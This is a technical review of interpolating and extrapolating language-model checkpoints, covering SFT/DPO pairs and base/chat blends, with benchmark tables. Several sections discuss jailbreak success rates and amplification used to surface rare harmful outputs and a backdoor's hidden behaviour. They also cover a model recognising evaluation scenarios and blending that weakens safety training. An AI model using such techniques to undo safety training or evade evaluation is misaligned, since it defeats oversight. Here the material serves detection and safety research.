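In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) come closer to DPO, though with tiny models of about 3 million parameters. They trained the models on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and text counted as unsafe. The right response to an unsafe input was a single "null" token, which stood for a refusal. They then safety-tuned separate copies of the same instruction-tuned model by supervised training, by DPO and by unlearning, which directly lowers the probability of unsafe outputs.

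One study moved the weights along the line from the instruction-tuned model ($\alpha=0$) through each safety-tuned model ($\alpha=1$), up to $\alpha=1.5$. As $\alpha$ increased, the network's internal representations of safe and unsafe inputs moved steadily further apart. Beyond $\alpha=1$, the model safety-tuned with supervised fine-tuning became harder to fool with jailbreaks (inputs disguised to get past the safety training) and kept its performance on safe inputs. The DPO and unlearning models showed no such benefit.

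The DPO model still had plenty of room to improve, since two of the three kinds of jailbreak succeeded against it more than 96% of the time at the higher of the two learning rates. So the extra separation between safe and unsafe inputs did not increase robustness. This result differs from ExPO's, but the two experiments measure different things, and one uses a network thousands of times smaller than the other's.

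Jain and colleagues also use a different version of DPO. In the notation used earlier, they minimise $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta(y_w)-\gamma\rho_\theta(y_l))$, with $\beta=0.1$ for preferred answers and $\gamma=0.01$ or $0.002$ for rejected ones. Lowering the log-probabilities of both answers by the same amount raises this loss but leaves the standard DPO loss unchanged (derived here). Their version therefore discourages likelihood displacement, so its smooth behaviour along the line is weak evidence about models with severe displacement.

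Jain and colleagues also interpolated between pairs of the safety-tuned models, such as the DPO and unlearning versions. Performance on safe inputs held up throughout. Jailbreaks gradually became less successful as the weights moved from a weaker method to a stronger one, such as from supervised training to unlearning. These models probably blend so easily because they share a starting point and were trained only briefly. The result shows that models trained by different safety methods can be compatible, but not how an SFT checkpoint blends with its own DPO successor.

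Merges of models trained with DPO, KTO and ORPO raise the same difficulty. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. If all three start from one SFT checkpoint and the merge weights them equally, then

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_{\text{SFT}}+\tfrac13\big(\Delta_{\text{DPO}}+\Delta_{\text{KTO}}+\Delta_{\text{ORPO}}\big)$$

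The merge contains only a third of the DPO change. If it beats all three parents, the methods' errors may be cancelling out, or each method may have overshot, in which case a weaker version of any one of them would have done as well. Scoring $\theta_{\text{SFT}}+\tfrac13\Delta_{\text{DPO}}$ and the equivalent blends for the other two methods would help to separate these explanations. If the three changes are equally long and at right angles to one another, the merge is only 58% as far from the SFT checkpoint as each parent is (derived here), so a fair comparison would also include a DPO blend at $\alpha=0.58$.

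## Experiments that blend output distributions

Few experiments have blended the logits of an SFT checkpoint with those of the DPO model trained from it, and those blends mostly score between the two original models. Other studies of logit blending use RLHF models, ordinary fine-tunes or successive releases of a chatbot. They can't isolate the effect of DPO, but they test the mathematics on real models, including at large values of $\alpha$, where it predicts problems.

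### Blends compared with retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested whether a logit blend at $\alpha$ behaves like a model retrained with penalty $\beta/\alpha$. In the simplest test, they trained the language model T5-small to summarise texts and then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on length. A summary of 40 to 50 tokens earned 0, and any other length earned −1. Blended and retrained models earned similar rewards at each $\alpha$ and produced similar ranges of lengths. Both kinds of model wrote worse summaries as the reward rose, because the reward did not depend on content.

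In a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues used Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained a larger model, T5-Large, with reinforcement learning at $\beta=0.1$, then tried six values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2, a much larger model from Google, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. Blended and retrained models had similar win rates, even above $\alpha=1$, and some settings above 1 beat the original tuned model.

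The widening gap described earlier was measured differently, by how often a model gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Two models can therefore write equally good summaries while giving quite different probabilities to the same texts.

Neither of these experiments used DPO, but Liu and colleagues repeated the Reddit test with it. A blend with $\alpha$ below 1 did better than the DPO model, and the results of blended and retrained models were again correlated. If the DPO model also beat the SFT checkpoint, then the blend outperformed both of its parents, which are a clean pair. DPO probably changed the model in a useful direction but went too far, so undoing part of the change helped. A stronger penalty during training would have had much the same effect.

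### A gentler DPO run

Liu and colleagues blended the logits of Zephyr-7B's SFT checkpoint and DPO model at eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 and scored the answers on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The score was near its maximum at $\alpha=0.5$, and raising $\alpha$ above 1 improved it little or not at all.

They suspected that a model near $\alpha=0.5$ would keep more of the SFT checkpoint's mathematical ability. To check, they retrained Zephyr at $\beta=0.2$, the penalty that this blend approximates. The MT-Bench score was 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the released model. The other benchmarks changed much more:

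| | SFT checkpoint | DPO, β = 0.2 | Released DPO model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 43.58 | 54.72 | 57.45 |
| GSM8K | 36.47 | 30.02 | 12.74 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 59.78 | 61.55 | 59.23 |

The average peaks at the intermediate setting, although none of the six scores exceeds both neighbours by more than 0.4 points. The gentler run kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA with only 27% of the loss on GSM8K (calculated for this report). An average can therefore peak even if none of its component scores does, because the benefits of training appear earlier than the damage. These scores come from a retrained model, so they are only indirect evidence about the blend at $\alpha=0.5$.

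Individual answers can also mix the parents' behaviour. When Liu and colleagues asked for instructions for making a fake credit card, the SFT checkpoint gave them and the DPO model refused. At $\alpha=1/6$, the blended model condemned crime but then offered a general overview. This answer is in one sense between the parents' answers, but neither parent combined condemnation with help.

### Four more SFT and DPO pairs

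Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) provide a larger set of clean comparisons in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*. They trained an SFT checkpoint from each of four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then added one layer to each checkpoint and trained only that layer with DPO. To generate text, they ran the network with and without the extra layer and blended the two sets of logits.

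They tested $\alpha=0.5$, 1, 1.5 and 2 with greedy decoding. At $\alpha=0.5$, 27 of the 28 reported scores fall between the parent models' scores, by this report's count. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B's score on follow-up questions in MT-Bench, which the table shows with three other results for the same model. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a baseline's on difficult requests.

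| Qwen2.5-7B | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question | 7.43 | 8.17 | 8.21 | 8.48 | 8.51 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 7.01 | 7.53 | 6.70 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 8.3 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| GSM8K (%) | 82.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 |

One exception among 28 scores could be chance, especially as MT-Bench has only 80 follow-up questions, but the steady fall from $\alpha=0.5$ to $\alpha=2$ makes that less likely. An ordinary DPO model, for which Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights, scored 7.80 on the same questions, higher than both the SFT checkpoint and the best blend. The peak therefore seems to come from a fault in the one-layer version, which blending partly removed while keeping some of the benefit of DPO.

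The effect on mathematics scores depends on the starting model. DPO lowered the GSM8K score for Qwen2.5-7B, and the score kept falling as $\alpha$ rose. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO raised the score from 57.0% to 60.7%, but extrapolating to $\alpha=2$ lowered it to 54.7%, below the SFT checkpoint. The Llama score rose throughout interpolation between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, so interpolation alone would not have revealed the later drop.

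None of the four models collapsed at $\alpha=2$. Llama-3.1-8B's Arena-Hard score rose from 24.4% at $\alpha=1$ to 34.3% at $\alpha=2$. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rates of both Llama models peaked at $\alpha=1.5$, while the uncorrected rates rose slightly further at $\alpha=2$. Longer answers probably account for part of the apparent gain at $\alpha=2$, as they did when Zheng and colleagues extrapolated weights.

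### Amplifying the effects of a training run

Goodfire's method for exposing rare behaviour, now also called logit diff amplification, takes the later model's logits $h_1$ and adds $c$ times the change in logits, $h_1-h_0$. This gives a logit blend at $\alpha=1+c$.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, some of it bad. They asked the model an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful. When 5% of the training examples contained bad advice, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification at $\alpha=1.3$ raised this to 1 in 30. Across different shares of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. The fine-tuning used ordinary training on example answers rather than DPO.

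A coefficient of only $c=0.3$ can have such a large effect because small changes in token probabilities compound over a whole answer. Ignoring limits on which tokens the model may sample, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of at most $(p_1/p_0)^{0.3}$ when $\alpha$ goes from 1 to 1.3, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are its probabilities under the two models. For the harmful rate to rise 333-fold, fine-tuning must have made at least some harmful answers about 250 million times as likely. Over 40 tokens, that is an average factor of about 1.6 per token (derived here).

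The OLMo 2 1B experiment described earlier used a much larger setting, $\alpha=21$, after only 5% of a reinforcement learning run. Without amplification, the model complied in 1 of 300 samples even after 30% of the run. This setting is less extreme than it looks because, if logits changed in proportion to training, multiplying the first 5% of the change by 21 would give 105% of the full run (derived here). The amplified model complied about four times as often as the fully trained one, so the proportionality is rough at best. The estimate still explains why a setting that would break a finished model can work on an early checkpoint. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues' best weight extrapolation after 10% of DPO training used $\alpha=9$, which amounts to about 90% of a full run.

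Goodfire also tested a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that its developers had trained it to show only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in 1 of 5,000 ordinary samples and 1 of 50 amplified samples at $\alpha=2$. The researchers recommend amplification for finding such behaviour but not for measuring how common it is, because the method is designed to exaggerate it.

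Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using the method on a much larger model. Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and the final version. In artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either earlier model to call the situation a test. Amplification at $\alpha=2$ made it do so more often, and often earlier in its answer. In one example, the amplified model identified the test, but Sonnet 4 and the unamplified Sonnet 4.5 did not.

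The amplified model was also blunter with users who got facts wrong. Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and suggests that too much of this training could make a model rude. The two Claude releases differ in far more than preference training, so neither effect is evidence about DPO.

### How far amplification can go

No single value of $\alpha$ is safe for every pair of models, because the difference between their logits varies in size. Goodfire's researchers advise reducing $c$ as training proceeds and the logits move further apart. Too large a value makes the text incoherent. When Liu and colleagues used PaLM 2 with RLHF to rewrite lists of arguments as prose, an answer at $\alpha=2$ kept to the original points. At $\alpha=5$, the model copied the arguments almost word for word and inserted stray characters. Zephyr's logit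 blend produced text with words run together at $\alpha=10$.

Some behaviours may not appear at any setting that keeps the text readable. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that training may raise the logits of relevant tokens but leave those tokens very unlikely. By the time amplification makes them common, other tokens may have made the text incoherent. Their method avoids the problem by comparing the two models' logits on existing texts instead of generating new ones.

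Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, report a more severe loss of quality. They generated text with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while subtracting $a$ times the logits of a less restricted variant given a prompt that encouraged harmful answers. As $a$ rose from 0 to 1, harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score on requests that needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

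Their formula subtracts $a\,h_0$ from $h_1$ without adding $a\,h_1$ back, as ordinary extrapolation would, so it also shrinks the logits and makes sampling more random. At $a=0.5$, the result equals a blend at $\alpha=2$ with its logits halved. At $a=1$, only the difference between the models' logits remains, so two identical models would produce every token in the vocabulary with equal probability (derived here). The collapse is therefore poor evidence about where ordinary extrapolation fails. It may also have made the answers look safer, because nonsensical answers are rarely harmful.

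Restricting which tokens are eligible allows much stronger extrapolation. As $\alpha$ grows without bound, greedy decoding on a logit blend comes down to choosing the token with the highest ratio of later-model probability to earlier-model probability (derived here). *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to clean SFT and DPO pairs, and limits the eligible tokens with a cut-off on the DPO model's probabilities, like the one in contrastive decoding.

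The experiments covered four models and six preference datasets, with a reward model as the judge. In all 24 cases, the method earned more reward than greedy decoding from either parent model, and it won 60% to 99% of comparisons with the DPO model. For one Llama model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, DPO raised the average reward only from 0.58 to 0.68, while choosing tokens by the ratio of the two models' probabilities raised it to 2.21. So even when DPO raises reward only slightly, moving further in the same direction can raise it much more.

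Without the cut-off, the text usually degenerates. The cut-off excludes tokens like "NetMessage", but it is also needed because, as Berdoz and colleagues explain, the rule alone would pass over words needed for grammar. These words are often likely under both models, so their ratio is close to 1.

### Predicting rare behaviour from blends

Pernice and Aranguri predict rare compliance with harmful requests using a method they call Logit Path Extrapolation. They blend Qwen 3 4B ($\alpha=1$) with a less safety-trained variant of it ($\alpha=0$), a pair that does not isolate DPO either.

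The procedure starts at $\alpha=0.95$ and moves towards the variant, taking 10 samples at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then moves back towards the original model, taking up to 100 samples per blend, and stops when none comply. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extrapolates to $\alpha=1$.

To test Logit Path Extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri chose prompts with which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 samples. They tried to identify which of these prompts would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000 samples. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. However, this test measures only how well the method ranks prompts, so the result would be the same if every estimated rate were three times too high.

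The line should be nearly straight if one choice, such as the opening word, decides whether the model complies. The logarithm of the odds of complying is then exactly linear in $\alpha$, and for rare events the odds almost equal the probability. At a compliance rate of 50%, the curve of log probability against $\alpha$ is half as steep as when compliance is rare (derived here). This explains why the pattern appears only at lower rates, and why a straight fit that includes rates near 50% overestimates the rare end.

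For example, suppose the variant complies 99% of the time and the original model 0.001% of the time. As $\alpha$ rises from 0.30 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05, the blends' compliance rate falls from 44% to 1.4%. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these six rates predicts 0.0028% at $\alpha=1$, almost three times the true rate (derived here). Sampling adds to the error. With 100 samples per blend, a blend can be included in the fit only if it gives at least one compliant answer, so no measured rate in the fit can be below 1%. This makes the line too flat where compliance is rare.

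If the models comply in different words, the projection can instead underestimate the original model's compliance rate. Suppose the variant gives a compliant answer starting with "Sure" in 90% of samples, while the original model does so once in 100 million. Both models also give a compliant answer starting with "Certainly" once in 10,000 samples. In the blends where compliance is common, nearly all compliant answers start with "Sure". Even a perfect projection of that trend would predict that the original model complies once in 100 million samples, when it actually complies about once in 10,000 (derived here). DPO could create this situation, since it sometimes moves probability to answers that were rare before training.

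### Testing the straight line

The best test of the pattern so far is Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on secure code and tried to estimate how often the models still wrote insecure code. The model before this training is $\alpha=0$, and the model after it is $\alpha=1$. They extrapolated to values of $\alpha$ below 0 until insecure code became common. This experiment did not use DPO either.

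In one example, a secure program should compare two secret codes in a way that does not leak information through its running time. A straight line through the failure rates of four blends between $\alpha=-4.5$ and $\alpha=-3$ came within a factor of about 2.5 of the true rates at both 0 and 1. It needed about 87 times fewer samples than counting the failures directly. The researchers attribute part of this success to luck, and give an exact formula for how far such a curve departs from a straight line:

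$$\frac{\mathrm{d}^2}{\mathrm{d}\alpha^2}\log P(\alpha)=\mathrm{Var}(G\mid\text{failure})-\mathbb{E}[V\mid\text{failure}]$$

Here $P$ is the failure rate and $G$ is the rate at which the log-probability of a particular text changes with $\alpha$. $V$ is the variance of the log-ratios of all possible next tokens, summed over the tokens of that text. If only one text counts as a failure, the first term is zero and the curve is concave, as proved earlier. If different failures respond differently to $\alpha$, the first term can outweigh the second, making the curve convex.

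Reichherzer and colleagues also get the slope of the curve at a single blend by averaging $G$ over the failures, so they don't need to fit a line through several blends. With the same number of labelled samples and over the same 32 failure rates, this method had a median error of a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four blends.

For longer programs, 10 of 12 estimates were higher than the direct counts and two were lower, though chance could explain all but four of the overestimates and one of the underestimates. In that one underestimate, the estimate was about 1 failure in 100,000, and the direct count was 8. This fits the "different words" explanation, because training had targeted an unsafe way of loading files, but all the failures counted in the fine-tuned model used the safe method and then mishandled an error. For 29 failure rates on shorter programs, the estimates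 were 9% too low on average, a difference too small to distinguish from no bias (derived here).

Starting too close to saturation, where nearly every sample fails, caused much larger errors. In one case, the selected blend failed on 698 of 1,024 samples, and extending its slope would have overestimated the failure rates of the two original checkpoints by factors of 10.8 and 71. After seeing this case, the researchers added a rule to give no estimate if more than half the samples fail. In a separate test of 35 failure rates, moving the measurement one unit of $\alpha$ closer to saturation also left only six estimates within a factor of three of the direct counts.

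## Released model pairs and comparison cases without preference training

Blends of released models have shown some of the clearest peaks in accuracy and one of the steepest changes in behaviour. The models in each pair differ by several training stages, so experiments on models without preference training help narrow down the cause.

### Accuracy peaks between base and chat models

Hu and colleagues blended the weights of the base and chat releases of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 at nine settings, from $\alpha=0.1$ to 0.9. They mainly used SLERP, but repeated most of the sweeps with linear interpolation and with DARE-TIES, which drops a random part of the weight change, rescales the rest and resolves conflicts between positive and negative changes. The three methods gave similar curves for accuracy and calibration.

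The tests included three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks). They also included two benchmarks where the model writes out its answer, IFEval and the hardest problems in MATH (a collection of school competition problems). For the multiple-choice tests, Hu and colleagues also measured expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by the model's confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.5 means confidence is off by 50 percentage points on average.

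The table gives the MMLU-Pro results with SLERP. The gain over the better parent is in percentage points (calculated here).

| Model | Base (%) | Chat (%) | Best blend (%) | α of best blend | Gain over better parent | Calibration error, chat | Calibration error, best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.94 | 29.80 | 30.56 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.35 | 39.82 | 44.25 | 0.4 | 1.90 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
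| Gemma 3 27B | 49.39 | 47.80 | 51.91 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.73 | 28.08 | 29.35 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.12 | 32.77 | 37.82 | 0.9 | 5.05 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.55 | 43.07 | 45.82 | 0.7 | 2.27 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.72 | 37.72 | 37.72 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

For the two largest Gemma models, the blends beat the better parent, which was the base model in both cases, by about 2 points. Hu and colleagues report gains of more than 4 points because they compare the blends with the chat model. The 2-point gains are too large to put down to chance, since MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and each score therefore has a standard error of about 0.45 points (derived here). The result also doesn't depend on one lucky setting, because all nine blends of Gemma 3 27B beat both parents, as did seven of the nine for the 12B model.

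The GPQA peaks are less certain. Every model has one, but they range from 0.3 to 1.9 points, and a single GPQA score has a standard error of at least 1.4 points (derived here). On BBH, the two larger Qwen models gain between 1 and 2 points over their better parent, and the 4B and 12B Gemma models gain nothing. On IFEval, no blend beats its chat model, and on MATH the largest gain is 0.6 points.

This difference between the tests fits the earlier arithmetic. A multiple-choice test compares the scores of a few fixed options, so a blend can choose a correct option that both parent models rank second. Written answers depend on skills the base model mostly lacks, such as following a format, so adding more of the base model tends to make the answers worse.

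Hu and colleagues also conclude that the benefit of blending grows with model size. The Gemma results support this, but in the Qwen results the 3B model gains more than twice as much as the 7B model. The 3B result is doubtful, though, for a reason that affects the whole study.

### A break next to the chat model

Many of the curves jump between $\alpha=0.9$ and the chat model at $\alpha=1$. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU-Pro, the calibration error rises by 0.035 from 0.8 to 0.9, by 0.103 from 0.9 to 1, and by only 0.015 from 1 to 1.1. The researchers may have tested the blends and the chat model differently, for example with different prompt formats, although the paper does not mention any such difference. This is a simpler explanation than a real property of the weights, since it would be a strange coincidence for the weights to produce a steep step exactly at the released model.

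The IFEval scores are another reason to suspect the testing. Linear interpolation and SLERP produce almost the same weights for these models, and at $\alpha=0.7$ both Qwen2.5-7B blends score 45.8% on MMLU-Pro. However, the same two blends score 34.0% and 55.8% on IFEval. At $\alpha=0.2$, the linear blend scores 23.1% on IFEval, below both parents, but the SLERP blend scores 35.5%. The linear blend's dip is therefore unlikely to be a real effect of blending.

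One way to check the accuracy peaks is to ignore the chat model's score and treat $\alpha=0.9$ as the endpoint (calculated here). The gain on MMLU-Pro is still 1.9 points for Gemma 3 12B and 2.1 points for the 27B model. It shrinks to 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and disappears for Qwen2.5-3B, because that model's accuracy rises all the way to $\alpha=0.9$. The two larger Gemma models therefore give the best evidence that a blend of a base and a chat model can beat both.

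### What the best blends give up

The blend with the best MMLU-Pro score is often a poor chat model. For Gemma 3 12B at $\alpha=0.4$, the IFEval score falls from the chat model's 77.1% to 40.7%, so the blend keeps only 37% of what post-training added. Gemma 3 27B at $\alpha=0.8$ is a better compromise because it beats both the base and chat models on all three multiple-choice tests and keeps 92% of the IFEval gain (calculated here).

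Blending also weakens the effect of safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language in which higher scores are safer, the Gemma 3 12B chat model scores 86.4% and the base model 43.2%. The blends stay at about the base model's level up to $\alpha=0.5$ and reach only 58.2% at 0.9, though the jump from there to the chat model's score may again reflect different test conditions. All nine Qwen2.5-7B blends score slightly below the base model, at 57.8% to 59.3% compared with 60.3%. Hu and colleagues state that no blend is less safe than the base model, and chance could explain differences this small.

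On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Gemma 3 12B scores 56.2% as a base model, 56.4% as a chat model and up to 58.8% as a blend. If blending makes it easier to pick correct answers in general, it would do so for dangerous subjects too.

Extrapolation gives no benefit. Every score for Gemma 3 12B is lower at $\alpha=1.1$ than at 1. By $\alpha=2$, IFEval falls to 10.3%, below the base model, and MMLU-Pro falls to 11.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. ExPO improved preference-tuned models at similar values of $\alpha$, but it extrapolated only along the short step from the SFT checkpoint.

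### Why calibration recovers

On GPQA, post-training raises the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% but hardly changes their accuracy. Hu and colleagues explain the recovery by the shape of the loss landscape. In their account, post-training pushes a model into a sharp minimum where it is overconfident, and blending moves it back towards the flat region around the base model. They do not measure how sharp the minima are. They also compare blending to Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of many plausible models and so tends to be less certain than any one of them.

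Averaging the two models' scores explains much of the effect without any claim about the landscape (derived here). Suppose the base model gives its top option of four 40% and each of the others 20%, and the chat model gives its top option 90% and each of the others 3.3%. A logit blend at $\alpha=0.5$ gives its own top option 71% if the two models have the same top option and 60% if they differ. The real midpoint of Gemma 3 12B has a GPQA accuracy of 35.2% and a calibration error of 0.272. If it is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 62%, which is within the range that averaging predicts.

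Calibration and accuracy can also recover separately. Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence, divides all of a model's logits by one number. This changes the model's confidence but not how the options rank, so it can't produce a peak in accuracy, which requires a change in the top-ranked option.

Lower confidence helps on tasks where variety matters. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give in surveys and experiments. The best blend scores 20.4, the chat model 18.2 and the base model 7.7.

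### From direct answers to explicit reasoning

Wu and colleagues divide the path from the direct-answering Qwen3-4B Instruct model ($\alpha=0$) to the Qwen3-4B Thinking model ($\alpha=1$) into three stages. The table gives average scores over repeated attempts, which show the stages more clearly than the share of problems solved at least once.

| α | AIME 2025: mean score (%) | AIME 2025: tokens per answer | GPQA-Diamond: mean score (%) | GPQA-Diamond: tokens per answer |
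|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 15,097 | 41.3 | 570 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 16,794 | 48.9 | 1,107 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 12,448 | 61.3 | 5,634 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 64.5 | 7,548 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 12,681 | 66.2 | 8,769 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 17,574 | 66.2 | 8,427 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 22,813 | 65.8 | 9,114 |

In the first stage, up to $\alpha=0.4$, the blends solve more of the AIME problems at least once, but their average score rises slowly. In the second stage, between 0.4 and 0.6, explicit reasoning appears and the average score climbs by 15 points. In the third stage, the answers get longer and the gains shrink. From 0.6 to 0.8, the blends use 39% more tokens and gain another 9.5 points on AIME, but from 0.8 to 1 they use a further 30% and gain nothing. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has levelled off by 0.6.

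The same three stages appear in a larger Qwen3 pair, where explicit reasoning emerges between 0.5 and 0.8. They also appear when Wu and colleagues blend Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason.

The sudden start of explicit reasoning is consistent with a smooth change in the underlying probabilities (derived here). Suppose the log-odds of reasoning explicitly rise linearly with $\alpha$, as they would for a single choice under logit interpolation. On AIME, 1.4% of answers contain explicit reasoning at $\alpha=0.4$ and 59.6% at 0.5. The line through those two points predicts 99.4% at 0.6, and the measured figure is 100.0%. On IFEval, the same calculation predicts 99.7%, and the measured figure is 99.6%. A linear change in log-odds is enough to produce a sudden switch if each parent strongly favours its own style.

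The measure also exaggerates the switch. Wu and colleagues count an answer as explicit reasoning only if it contains the marker that closes the reasoning section. In one example, the blend at $\alpha=0.4$ already reasons at length about the user's question, but then writes a tool-call marker where the closing marker should be. In the same example, the parent Instruct model gives only its answer, and the parent Thinking model reasons and closes the section correctly.

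A missing end-of-reasoning marker may contribute to the dip on IFEval. Without it, the scorer may treat the reasoning as part of the answer, which then breaks rules about length or format. *Thinking at the Right Size* traces lower IFEval scores to malformed reasoning markers in a different set of merged Qwen3 models. The missing marker cannot explain the whole dip, since 98% of the IFEval answers at $\alpha=0.4$ lack it and the blend still scores 70%. Scoring the answers with and without the marker separately would show how much it matters.

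At the bottom of the dip ($\alpha=0.5$), the blend follows the instructions at least once in eight tries on 93.0% of prompts, close to the Thinking model's 94.5%. It can still follow most of the instructions, but less reliably. Sampling settings do not cause the dip. Wu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings at $\alpha=0.4$, and the IFEval score varied by only 1.6 points.

They also tested which weights are responsible for the change by blending some of the 36 layers at $\alpha=0.8$ and leaving the rest as in the Instruct model. Blending only the middle third produced explicit reasoning in 11% of AIME answers, blending only the last third produced it in 31%, and blending both produced it in all of them. The combined effect is more than the sum of the separate effects, although a steep curve in the log-odds would also make two modest effects produce a complete switch.

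### Smooth loss between the same kinds of model

*Thinking at the Right Size*, published in August 2026, found no sharp barrier in loss when interpolating weights between the Qwen3-4B base model and three post-trained versions, including the Instruct and Thinking models that Wu and colleagues used. The same was true of smaller copies, made by removing about half the layers and training what remained to imitate the full model. Accuracy on generated answers followed similar trends. These results are a counterexample to the idea that the path from a base model to a post-trained one is generally rough.

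The loss rose towards the post-trained end because the researchers measured it on ordinary text like that used in pre-training. This loss can change smoothly even when behaviour changes abruptly, because it averages over a huge number of tokens, while the choice to start reasoning may depend on only one or two that never occur in ordinary text. A smooth loss curve therefore rules out general damage to the blends, but not a sudden change of style.

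Wu and colleagues also made one blend of the Thinking model with the base model. At $\alpha=0.8$, with the base model supplying the other 20%, the average AIME score was 67.7%, compared with 80.4% for the Thinking model alone and 80.5% when the Instruct model supplied the 20%. A small share of base model can therefore lower scores on hard problems substantially, even along a path where the loss changes smoothly.

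### Why these pairs cannot isolate preference training

If a chat model went through SFT, preference training and some further reinforcement learning, blending it linearly with its base model gives

$$\theta_\alpha=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\Delta_{\text{SFT}}+\Delta_{\text{pref}}+\Delta_{\text{RL}})$$

Varying $\alpha$ scales all three changes together. A peak at $\alpha=0.5$ could mean that preference training went too far, that SFT did, or that the two interact.

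A researcher testing preference training alone would apply the full SFT change and scale only the preference-training change, as in $\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta_{\text{SFT}}+\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{pref}}$. The Qwen3 pair is even further from such a test, because its two models are the final models from separate post-training runs, and blending them mixes two sets of changes.

### Peaks from supervised training alone

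Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that averaging checkpoints from a single SFT run can also produce a model that beats both parents. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten epochs. As training continued, the models got better at solving a problem in one try (Pass@1) but worse at solving it at least once in many tries (Pass@k). The later checkpoints used a single line of reasoning for each problem, so extra tries mostly repeated the same answer.

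The researchers then averaged the weights of the first saved checkpoint, taken after one epoch, with those of the last. Some blends had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the first, and $\alpha=0.5$ generally worked well. Both parents were trained only on example solutions, so neither preference training nor reinforcement learning is necessary for a peak. The researchers found a similar result when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general reasoning data and tested it on the 2024 AIME, but its developer had already post-trained that starting model.

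Pass@k depends on how a model spreads its successes. Imagine a test with two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, and another solves each of them half the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but with four tries the first model still averages 50% and the second reaches 94%. If $\rho$ is the chance of solving a problem in one try, Dang and colleagues show that for $k\ge2$

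$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Pass@}k]\;\le\;1-\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}$$

The limit falls when the model's average failure rate across problems rises, and also when its success rate varies more between problems. Raising the sampling temperature reduces this variation but raises the average failure rate. Averaging the checkpoints reduced both the variation and the average failure rate.

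This also matters for the Gemma chat models. Hu and colleagues associate overconfidence and a loss of variety with alignment, but Dang and colleagues found the same loss of variety after SFT alone, so a blend that restores variety could be reversing the effects of too much SFT.

Peaks also arise in image classifiers. In those that Kiss and colleagues studied, the gain averaged 0.18 points with a standard deviation of 0.14 over 100 comparisons, so the average is clearly above zero (derived here). When the researchers skipped matching up the neurons, the same blends did slightly worse than their nearer parents. When they removed 95% of the weights, which cut accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%, the gain from blending grew to about 1.5 points, so less accurate networks seem to gain more from blending.

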